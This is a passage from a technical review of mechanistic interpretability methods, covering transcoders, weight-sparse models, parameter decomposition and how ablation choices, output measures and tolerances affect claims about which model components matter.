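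Ablating e reveals the error. When a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, both e and g are 1. Setting e to 0 before it enters the second layer lowers i from 1 to 0, so e is necessary. The cross-layer transcoder's circuit has no path from e to i, so it predicts no change.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because having an active feature write to another layer adds little to the penalty, while activating a second feature adds more. The usual penalty depends on the length of all a feature's output weights taken together as one vector. Writing with equal strength to four layers instead of one doubles this length, since the square root of 4 is 2, whereas using four separate features would quadruple the total length.

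Critics objected that a single layer can compute this function, so it may not matter that the transcoder uses one step. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to explain how the original model computes its answer, and the original uses two steps. Critics also said that a difference in mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and that the researchers should have looked for such inputs. The researchers agreed that this would be a useful test but argued that two models could multiply numbers by different methods and still agree on every input.

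Such inputs can exist. For example, four features of the form ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each combination of signs, sum to i on all 16 training inputs. But at a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original network gives e = 2 and i = 1, while all four features are 0.

The evidence from real language models is less direct. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that layer-by-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while layer-by-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

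The two kinds of transcoder also led to different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence. The layer-by-layer version had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which helped to predict "sell". Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", and they had a similar effect in an invented licence. The researchers found no matching features in the cross-layer version, which suggested the model was simply reciting from memory. The true circuit is unknown, so either account could be wrong, but the intervention is evidence that the verb features matter.

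### Training models to be sparse

Another approach is to train the original model to be sparse, so that it needs no replacement. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero.

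They then searched for circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. Each node, which may be a neuron or a single channel in an attention head or the residual stream, is either kept or removed. The search optimises this choice to minimise both the error on the task and the number of nodes kept, while holding the removed nodes at their average activations. At the same level of performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar overall loss.

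The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that second signal determines the closing mark.

Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely reduced performance, so the circuit's nodes matter at least as a group. One circuit, which closes nested lists, also led to a correct prediction about the unpruned model. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal over the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the average and cause errors. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and the failures closely followed the strength of the channel that carries the average. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

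Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful. Resampled ablation would be a stricter test than mean ablation, and in early experiments it was much harder to pass. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability.

To study existing dense models, they trained sparse models alongside them, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In one example, they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, which sharply raised the dense model's probability of the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example. A sparse model used this way is a replacement model, so its circuits need the same checks on the original dense model as an attribution graph does.

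### Circuits that the search creates

A later replication confirmed that weight-sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, with mixed results on the third. It also found that the circuit search could produce small, readable circuits that misrepresent the model.

One task was to continue a prompt with "he" or "she" to match a name. The researcher replaced it with a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit with over 95 percent accuracy. Like Chang and Bergen's search through random weights, it had assembled a behaviour the model had no reason to learn. The nonsense circuit needed about 30 nodes and the real one about 10, so circuit size is some evidence of whether a behaviour is real.

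Components also changed roles when the search removed the nodes around them. One attention head attended mainly to the name in the original model but equally to every token in the extracted circuit. The circuit worked only because the remaining channels carried little information except at names. In another circuit, a node that had responded to men's names responded to women's names instead.

A test on new inputs gave the clearest evidence of a mismatch between the circuits and the original model. Each prompt contained two names, and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The prompts used to search for circuits always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. On new prompts with two men or two women, the original model was right 81 percent of the time, so it could not have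 relied mainly on the opposite of the second name's gender. Yet many of the 77 circuits that met the target on the original prompts gave the correct word almost no probability on the new ones.

These failures are evidence against the search method but not necessarily against weight-sparse training. The replication also set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suggested that setting them to their average values might have been more faithful.

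Normalisation may be part of the problem, because it amplifies the few nodes that remain. Preventing this amplification made the circuits larger, but it improved their performance on the new prompts in only one of two models. The search also removes everything outside the circuit at once, so opposing effects can cancel. Parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into pieces, addresses this weakness by ablating the pieces in varied combinations.

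### Fewer edges without fewer nodes

Removing weights from a finished model can make its circuits look simpler than they are. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, removed 70 percent of the weights from a vision transformer and retrained it briefly. Its accuracy on photographs fell from 83.7 to 80.4 percent. Zhang then extracted circuits for 100 image categories using a search similar to that of Gao and colleagues:

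| Average circuit size | Dense model | 70% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dense model's edges | 32.4% | 12.9% |
| Share of the edges still present | 32.4% | 43.1% |
| Share of the nodes | 29.0% | 41.6% |

The sparse circuits had 2.5 times fewer edges, but removing 70 percent of an unchanged circuit's edges would have left 3.3 times fewer. The circuits therefore made up a larger share of the remaining edges and nodes. Individual neurons were also no more specific to one category.

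Removing weights did not systematically improve the attribution scores for input pixels. Zhang tested the scores by starting with a blank image, revealing pixels in order of their scores, and measuring how quickly the model's confidence rose. A second test removed pixels in the same order and measured how quickly confidence fell. Results on the first test improved slightly when Zhang removed 10 to 30 percent of the weights, but fell from a peak of 0.714 to 0.663 at 70 percent. The second test gave its best result at 70 percent, but this is not good evidence of more accurate attribution, because a model that loses confidence whenever any pixels are missing would also do better on the second test and worse on the first.

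Other ways of making a model sparse may work better. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) trained existing language models of up to 7 billion parameters to use less than 0.5 percent of their attention connections, with no loss of performance on the original training data. The resulting circuits had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. The training had already removed most connections, which presumably explains some of the reduction in edges, but the reduction in heads differs from Zhang's result.

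The size of a circuit also depends on the search method. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) introduces a search for vision transformers that found, at similar accuracy, circuits about 10 times sparser than those from the best attribution-based method. Gao and colleagues also found much smaller circuits with their learned search than by keeping the nodes with the highest attribution scores. A circuit built from attribution scores can therefore be much larger than necessary, but an aggressive search may find a smaller circuit that the model doesn't use.

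### One behaviour with many circuits

Different searches might find different circuits, even if every circuit works. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model must predict D. They divided tokens into four groups by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed group as a control. They ran three searches for each group in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

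The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. However, further tests contradicted the idea that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. Edges found only for one group also improved performance on the others. A core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance, and internal activations were interchangeable between groups. Repeated searches within the same group also gave different circuits.

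Makou and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy. Their search discards edges one at a time, so when two edges carry the same information, small differences between prompts can determine which one stays.

A common way of evaluating circuits hides differences between them. It keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If the search selects one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, the test also keeps the other 49. Keeping only the selected edges gave lower accuracy and showed that different circuits performed the same task.

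A component's absence from one circuit is therefore poor evidence that the component doesn't matter. Even if the circuit is a sufficient set, a component outside it may be able to replace one inside. In the majority vote with nine components, every minimal circuit has five members and leaves out four components that are just as important. If the circuit has passed only the weaker test of ablating everything outside it at once, a component outside it may even be necessary. In a − b + c, for example, b and c are both necessary even though a circuit that keeps only a passes this test.

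Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most of the circuits. This works well when the circuits share a core, as they did in the Pythia models, but less well when many components are interchangeable. In the majority vote, each component belongs to more than half of the minimal circuits, so the rule would keep all nine. If any three of the nine were enough to produce the output, each would belong to a third of the minimal circuits, and the rule would keep none.

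## Measuring causal sparsity by ablation

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, with the aim that only a few pieces matter on any one input. Counting those pieces directly measures causal sparsity, provided there is a sound way to decide which ones matter. The researchers who developed the approach first used gradient attribution to decide, then replaced it with ablation.

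### Choosing pieces by gradient

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Each piece is a full set of weights for the network, so it can span several layers. Training rewards pieces that add up to the original weights and that each involve few layers and few directions. To make sure that only a few pieces matter on each input, it also repeats two steps:

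1. Run the original network on an input and use gradients to estimate how much each piece contributes to the output.
2. Add up only the k pieces with the highest scores, run the network with those weights alone, and adjust the pieces to bring the output closer to the original.

Braun and colleagues would have preferred to measure importance exactly, but that would take one run for every combination of ablations, or about a million runs per input with just 20 pieces.

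APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with only small errors. However, it cannot measure causal sparsity, because the researcher has to choose k in advance (in practice, as an average over a batch of inputs). The results were also sensitive to this choice, and nobody knows the right k for a real model.

Later in 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues gave two more reasons for replacing APD with Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD). Every APD piece takes as much memory as the whole network, and gradients can give a wrong estimate of causal importance. For example, APD would rank a saturated piece last even if removing it would change the output a lot.

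### Learning how far each piece can be ablated

SPD uses much smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction in the matrix's input and writes to one direction in its output. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so SPD can separate computations that share neurons.

For each piece c and input x, a small trained network predicts a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means that ablating the piece, fully or partly, should leave the output unchanged, and an importance of 1 means that the piece must stay intact. Training tests these predictions by multiplying every piece by a mask:

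m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

Here r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1. With an importance of 0.6, the mask is between 0.6 and 1, and with an importance of 0, it can take any value from 0 to 1.

The reconstruction loss is the average difference between the masked and original outputs:

L_recon = average over r of D( f(x | masked weights), f(x | original weights) )

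For language models, D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. This loss alone would not produce a sparse explanation, because predicting an importance of 1 for every piece makes every mask 1 and reproduces the output perfectly. SPD therefore adds a penalty on the importances, with p > 0:

L_importance = Σ_c |g_c(x)|ᵖ

The total importance in this procedure estimates K, the size of the smallest sufficient set, and equals K for two functions from earlier. For max(a, b) at a = b = 1, if a has an importance of 1 and b has 0, the output stays at 1 whatever mask b receives, so the total is 1. For a − b + c, any importance below 1 would let a random mask change the output, so all three components need an importance of 1 and the total is 3. An importance of 0 doesn't mean that a component is irrelevant, since b could have replaced a in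 the first function.

SPD recovered the mechanisms of the toy networks used to test APD, and of two harder ones on which APD had struggled.

### Searching for harmful combinations

Random masks can miss the combinations that do the most damage. Suppose a decomposition labels 100 pieces unimportant. Fifty of them each add 0.1 to a logit and the other 50 each subtract 0.1, so their effects cancel in the intact model. Random masks typically change the logit by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 that subtract raises it by 5.

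Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for such combinations in adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), published in 2026. The search repeatedly adjusts the numbers r, within the range 0 to 1, in the direction that most increases the divergence from the original output, instead of drawing them at random. It can ablate any weights that the pieces don't account for, but not pieces with an importance of 1, because their masks are always 1. Training reduces the damage from both random and adversarial masks. When the researchers trained without the search, adversarial masks could make the predictions worse than random guessing.

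VPD also has a new penalty that discourages one piece from serving several unrelated functions. When p is close to 0, the penalty for one piece that matters at 8 token positions is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4. For two pieces that matter at 4 positions each, the total penalty is 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6.

The lookup-table decomposition described earlier shows why it is necessary to test every combination of ablations. A simplified version uses a network that multiplies its input by a weight of 2. For three training inputs, the decomposition has one piece with a weight of 2 for each input and a fourth piece with a weight of −4, so the total is 2. Each input's own piece gives the right output alone, so a test that ablates the other three together finds that only one piece matters. But keeping only two of the weight-2 pieces doubles the output, and removing any single piece from the full set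 also changes it. Testing every combination therefore shows that all four pieces are necessary, so the decomposition is not sparse.

The stricter test also lets us combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output on one input and a second set explains the output on another, keeping both sets should preserve both outputs. But in the lookup table, keeping the pieces for two inputs gives the wrong output on both.

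### What the count of 205 means

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model mentioned earlier. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces across 24 weight matrices, and 9,972 of those pieces remained in use after training. On average, 205 pieces were important at each token position, including 19 in the second layer and 92 in the last.

How well those 205 preserve the model's predictions depends on what happens to the rest:

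| Pieces kept | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Important pieces, with random masks on the rest | 2.84 |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 |

The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training, so removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces has a real cost. Adversarial masks do far more damage:

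| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would normally have a divergence of at most 10.8. The extra steps only find worse combinations that the decomposition already allowed, and a longer search might find even worse ones.

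The 205 pieces are therefore not a sufficient set at any useful tolerance. They roughly preserve the output under random ablations and under ablations that a short search can find. The smallest set that would preserve the output under every combination of ablations is probably larger, but the experiment doesn't prove this because some other set might do better.

The count also doesn't identify a unique set of pieces. When the researchers compared decompositions trained from different random starting points, the average similarity between each piece and its closest match was only 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical. Untrained pieces scored 0.01. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

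They think that full robustness may be too strict a requirement. In the example with 100 small effects, an explanation that included every piece would be much longer but hardly more useful, because the effects add up only under a carefully chosen combination of ablations. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would ablate the pieces that matter for biology, and those are unlikely to be the worst combination for an unrelated input. They accept that an explanation robust only to realistic ablations will be "mostly" faithful.

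This is a good reason to tolerate failures that depend on the noise in a single input, but perhaps not a divergence of 40.2. The researchers made the search use the same values of r for all 128 text sequences in a batch so that it would find systematic flaws instead of exploiting noise. But it could still adjust tens of thousands of values to suit those sequences, so applying the same values to new text would help show how much of the damage is systematic. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robust decompositions are possible.

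### Six pieces or 150

The type of ablation can greatly change how many pieces are counted, even for a single prediction. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction, they kept 6 if they removed all the others at once and 150 if they tested random and adversarial combinations of ablations.

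| Treatment of the other pieces | Probability of "her" with 6 pieces | Probability of "her" with 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form a plausible circuit. Some carry gender information from "princess" to "lost", while others detect the verb and promote a pronoun. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they leave out the pieces that suppress competing predictions, so the circuit fails when an adversarial mask restores certain pieces that promote those predictions. When all the other pieces are absent, both circuits also give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which suggests that they don't fully reproduce its computation.

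The search that kept six pieces also used a penalty on importance 11 times heavier than the other search's. A heavier penalty favours a shorter list, so it may explain part of the gap. A second example, in which the model has to close an angle bracket, is a better comparison because the penalties differed only by a factor of two. The searches kept 14 and 158 pieces there, so the type of ablation probably explains most of the difference.

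The bracket example also shows that a group of pieces the full model needs can look dispensable when it is tested with everything outside the circuit removed. When the researchers ablated the circuit's second-layer attention-output pieces in the full model, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they ablated the same pieces with everything outside the circuit already removed, the probability stayed close to 1.

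### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

VPD selects pieces by ablation but uses gradients to draw the connections between them. The weight of an edge is gradient times activation, as in the graphs built from transcoders, but VPD also multiplies it by the source's causal importance. It blocks the gradient through all other pieces to isolate direct effects.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the result an attribution graph and distinguish it from a computational graph. An attribution graph records how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular prompt. A computational graph gives the function that connects them, so someone could calculate the output without the original model. For example, if y = ReLU(x − 1) and x = 3, the edge weight (gradient times activation) is 3, while y is 2. The formula also gives y = 1 at x = 2 and y = 0 at x = 0.5, which can't be worked out from the edge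 weight alone.

The edges therefore need separate evidence, even if ablation supports the choice of pieces. Edge scores can also be too small where attention is saturated, as they can be in attribution patching. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their graphs are incomplete explanations.

### Why published counts differ

Other studies have produced similar-looking numbers by very different methods. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, most of which are zero on any given token. They scored the features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B by attribution patching and counted those that scored above a threshold. Arora and colleagues counted the neurons needed for subject-verb agreement, as described earlier.

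| Study | Unit | Behaviour | Test | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Rank-one pieces of weight matrices | All predictions on general text | Random and adversarial ablation | 205 of 9,972 per token position |
| Sarkar and Deka | Autoencoder features in one layer | General text | Attribution score above a threshold | 328 of 16,384 |
| Arora and colleagues | Neurons at particular token positions | Subject-verb agreement | Mean ablation of all other neurons at once | About 200 |

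The numbers are close by coincidence. Comparisons within each study are more informative, because the researchers changed one factor and kept most others the same.

Arora and colleagues found that circuits were about 100 times smaller when they counted the neurons inside MLP layers instead of the coordinates of the layers' outputs. They suggest this is because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, whereas each output coordinate mixes many neurons.

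Sarkar and Deka used the same language model throughout. With their threshold fixed, increasing the number of features 64-fold raised their count from 328 to 1,427. Replacing the trained part of the autoencoder that decides which features are active with a random one raised the count from 328 to 3,040.

They also estimated the layer's causal dimensionality, which is the number of independent directions in it that affect the output. Their estimate was 1,990 out of a possible 2,304, or 86 percent. It is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 545 to 5,130, the upper end of which is more than twice the possible maximum. Still, the same layer can look sparse when researchers count features and dense when they count directions.

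Sarkar and Deka set the threshold to select the top 2 percent of 16,384 features, so the count of 328 reflects that choice rather than a property of Gemma. The same rule also gave 328 for a model with more than three times as many parameters. The informative result comes from holding the threshold fixed as the autoencoder got larger. The number of active features grew 15.6-fold, but the number above the threshold grew only 4.35-fold.

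That result also depends on the threshold. With a threshold ten times lower, the count grew 21-fold, and the study failed a robustness test set in advance. An appendix reports 4.0- to 4.7-fold growth for thresholds down to a quarter of the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold growth that the main text reports at 0.3 times the original. In VPD, the weight of the importance penalty similarly affects the count.

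Explaining one prediction takes fewer components than explaining all of them. "The princess lost" has three tokens, so at the average of 205 components per position, the model would use about 600 on it. The adversarial search, which targeted only the prediction "her", kept 150.

The choice of text also affects which components score highly. Sarkar and Deka tested whether their scores could recover 56 features that earlier work had linked to subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M. On prompts designed for that task, 55 of the features scored in the top 5 percent, but on general text the method recovered only about 4 percent of the 56.

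**Ablation type.** Sarkar and Deka compared attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate patching effects, with exact patching on 1,000 features. The rank correlation was 0.838 overall and above 0.95 among the top 5 percent, the range that determines their count. The gradient ranking was a poor guide to other interventions. Its correlation was only 0.36 with zero-ablation effects and 0.19 with mean-ablation effects, and the latter was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

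The count for subject-verb agreement may also be too low by a stricter standard, because Arora and colleagues did not test whether the 200 neurons would still be enough if some of the other neurons kept their normal values.

Researchers also choose whether to look for components that preserve a behaviour or components that disrupt it. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) look for the set of attention heads or neurons that changes a chosen measure the most when replaced together. In one application, the prompt is "The technician told the customer that she", and the replacement values come from the same prompt with "he". The measure is the change in the model's preference between a stereotypical continuation and an anti-stereotypical one.

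In GPT-2 small, replacing two heads together often had a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Yan and colleagues therefore search for whole sets of components, using masks between 0 and 1 and a penalty that pushes each mask towards 0 or 1. On GPT-2 medium, this search was 229 times faster than adding components one at a time and nearly as effective. It also found more effective sets than taking the components with the largest separate effects.

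The user chooses the maximum size of the set, so the size does not measure causal sparsity. The same algorithm can instead look for the smallest set that achieves a chosen effect, but the size of that set is still not comparable to K. In the vote among nine components, for example, requiring more votes increases K but reduces the number of ablations needed to change the output.

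## What evidence supports a claim that a component matters

People base several claims on attribution scores, and each claim needs its own experiment. The table lists five common claims. The result of each experiment depends on the chosen inputs, output measure, replacement values and tolerance.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The output would change without it | Ablate the component alone | The output stays the same |
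| It is enough to produce the output | Keep the component and ablate the others in many combinations | One combination that changes the output |
| It is a backup for another component | Ablate it with the other component present, then with the other component removed | Its effect is no larger after the removal |
| It plays no part | Ablate it in many settings of the other components | One setting in which the output changes |
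| These few components are all that matter | Show that nothing outside the group plays a part, even when members of the group are missing | One outside component that changes the output in some setting |

A single ablation can show only whether the output would change without the component. Ablating everything else at once cannot show that the component is sufficient, because opposing effects may cancel. Conditional co-ablation is one way to test whether another component compensates when the first is removed.

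### Why claims of absence need combinations

The claim that a component plays no part, and the claim that a few other components are all that matter, both imply that the component has no effect in any setting. An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence for either claim, because ablating a component that is normally used also changes nothing if another component can take over its role.

Testing a component while ablating random combinations of the others helps show whether it matters. If ablating the component has no effect in 300 such random settings, a researcher can be 95 percent confident that it would have an effect in fewer than 1 percent of them. But these tests may miss a backup that takes over only when five particular components are all missing. If each test ablates each component independently with a probability of 5 percent, those five will be missing together in only about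 one in 3.2 million tests.

Testing every combination of original and replacement values can still miss a dependence if the replacement values are unsuitable. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1 and ignores x₃. If all three inputs are 1 and the replacement value is 0, every combination gives an output of 0, so x₁ looks as irrelevant as x₃. But raising x₁ alone to 3 changes the output to 1. Their method therefore tests features on a range of inputs near the original one.

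For the claim that a few components are all that matter, Arora and colleagues use two scores. With C as the circuit, M as all components and v(S) as the average output when only S keeps its values, the scores are

faithfulness = [v(C) − v(∅)] / [v(M) − v(∅)]

completeness = [v(M∖C) − v(∅)] / [v(M) − v(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the output, and a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed. Completeness detects simple redundancy. For max(a, b) with both inputs at 1, the circuit {a} has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because b alone can produce the output.

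Both scores can still be perfect for a circuit that leaves out necessary components. In a − b + c with all inputs at 1, the circuit {a} has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, although ablating b or c alone changes the output. Both scores are computed by ablating a whole group at once, so b and c always cancel.

A stricter test is to remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model and check that both respond alike. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, and therefore about 67 million subsets. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) notes that the researchers who discovered the circuit sampled subsets because they found it infeasible to test them all.

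### A worked example with three components

In this invented example, an experimenter has tested every combination of three components, A, B and C, on one prompt. The score is the margin for the correct answer, and C has the highest attribution.

| Components removed | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0 |
| A | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| C | 3.0 | 0 |
| A and C | 2.9 | 0.1 |
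| B and C | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| A, B and C | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The interaction between A and B is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects:

2.2 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 2.05

An interaction of zero would mean that the effects add up. This one is positive and accounts for most of the joint effect.

At a tolerance of 0.2, neither A nor B is necessary, but removing both lowers the score by 2.2, so any sufficient set must contain at least one of them. They can largely replace each other. Removing A lowers the score by 0.1 when B is present and by 2.15 when B is missing. Removing B lowers it by 0.05 when A is present and by 2.1 when A is missing.

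These figures don't identify either component as the backup, because removing either one increases the other's effect by the same 2.05. To identify the backup, the experimenter would need to measure each component's direct contribution to the output before and after removing the other. The results also don't show that A or B is enough to produce the output, because the rest of the model stayed intact. The remaining 0.8 may come from other components or be the model's default preference.

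Despite C's high attribution score, the output did not depend on C in any of the four settings of A and B. Before concluding that C has no effect, the experimenter should check that the replacement value differed from C's actual value, then test other prompts and replacement values. C might also matter when a fourth component is missing. The high score could also be a correct gradient, since a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. With the same replacement values, the exact Shapley values for A, B and C would be 1.125, 1.075 and 0, so C's high score must come from a different method or reference point.

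### Removing a signal and restoring it

The experiments so far remove a signal from a normal run. An experimenter can also start with a corrupted prompt, such as one with a different name, and restore one component to its value from the normal run. Heimersheim and Nanda call removal noising and restoration denoising, and show that they find different components:

| How A and B produce the output | Remove one from the normal run | Restore one in the corrupted run |
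|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | The output breaks | The output stays broken |
| Either is enough | The output survives | The output recovers |

Restoration would reveal A and B in the invented example. If the corrupted run lacks only their signals, its score is 0.8. Restoring A raises the score to 2.95 and restoring B raises it to 2.9, while restoring C doesn't change it. With two extra runs, we would find a redundant pair that we would miss by removing one component at a time.

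A component whose restoration recovers the output may still depend on earlier components. In the toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", restoring the final neuron is enough to recover the answer, but that neuron's saved value already reflects the output of the earlier attention head. If the experimenter removes the head from a normal run, the circuit no longer produces "Prize".

The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what either test can find. When searching for components, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts, because these help show what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to use. For the indirect-object task, that means changing all the names, not just the recipient's.

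### How much the choice of ablation changes the result

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how far such choices move the score of one circuit. The published circuit for the indirect-object task kept 87 percent of GPT-2 small's margin when its discoverers set everything outside it to average values. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and varied the test:

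- Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score.
- Using resampled values instead of averages generally lowered it, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole components.
- Ignoring the token positions specified in the circuit lowered it.
- Calculating the averages from more prompts raised it.

Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0 and others above 100 percent. The test that best matched the original claim ablated connections at the specified token positions, and its median score was well over 100 percent.

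The score also depends on how researchers average the results. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 89 percent, but calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75 and 200 percent, which average to 137.5. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, where a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Because an average near 100 percent can hide large errors in both directions, they recommend reporting the worst cases too.

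The replacement value can change which circuit counts as correct, as Miller and colleagues showed with a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program. At each position, the program calculates the share of previous characters that are "x". One attention head uses the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input of the same length. The connection that carries this information therefore looks unnecessary under resampling, which leaves the information in place, but necessary under zero ablation, which removes it.

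An earlier study defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it with methods based on resampling, which appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the correct circuit, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly. Both definitions are valid, and the choice between them depends on whether the behaviour the researcher wants to explain includes keeping track of positions.

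Other results depend less on the choice of replacement values. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small on factual recall. The first MLP layer ranked highest whether activations were replaced with values from another prompt, averages or zeros, although the effect sizes differed. In *Thinking Sparks!*, by contrast, mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of attention heads, so the paper relied on zero ablation and treated its results only as evidence about complete removal.

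The unit of ablation can matter even more. In experiments by Makou and colleagues, the looser test, which keeps all of a component's outgoing connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Output measures and tolerances

In the invented example, removing A and B lowers the margin from 3.0 to 0.8, but the model still gives the correct answer. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that none of the three components mattered, alone or together. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for finding components and consider accuracy more suitable for checking a finished circuit.

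Probability is continuous but can exaggerate or hide an effect. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability from 0.2 to 1.5 percent, or from 27 to 73 percent, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit margin between two answers, because a component that adds a fixed amount to the margin gets the same score whatever the starting margin.

The margin between the two answers' logits can be misleading in restoration experiments. Suppose it is 3 on the normal prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that breaks the model, leaving it with no preference between the answers, would bring the margin to 0 and appear to restore half the behaviour. Looking at the two logits separately would help to detect this problem.

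A circuit can also reach the perfect faithfulness score of 1 by leaving out components that oppose the answer. If supporting components add 6 to the margin and opposing ones subtract 3, the full model has a margin of 3, and so does a circuit with half of the support and none of the opposition. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit had a faithfulness of 3.48. Lowering the threshold for including components generally brought the score closer to 1, but a larger circuit was sometimes less faithful than a smaller one.

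The tolerance also has to suit the claim. At 0.2, neither A nor B is necessary; at 0.07, only A is; and at 0.04, both are. Researchers should choose a tolerance before seeing the results, for instance by deciding how large a change would matter for the intended use.

### Held-out data and random controls

A search can select components that happen to suit its prompts, so the final test should use new prompts. Senthil Kumar used 2,000 examples to build each circuit and another 2,000 to select it, and held out 1,000 for the final test. Of the 96 circuits that met the accuracy target during selection, 91 also met it on the held-out examples. But these examples came from the same templates, so they could not detect circuits that worked only for that kind of sentence. Mueller recommends test data that differ from the search data in controlled ways.

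Removing any large group of components will probably damage a model, so researchers compare the group they are testing with a random one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* matches random groups to the circuit in the number and type of components. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers are only about 4 percent of the components but make up as much as 41 percent of a circuit. A random group matched only by number would consist almost entirely of attention heads, which are much smaller than whole MLP layers.

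Senthil Kumar compared removing a circuit with a random control. On the indirect-object task, removing the circuit lowered median accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, about chance, while removing the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. On subject-verb agreement, removing the circuit lowered accuracy from 0.74 to 0.22, while removing random connections lowered it to 0.62.

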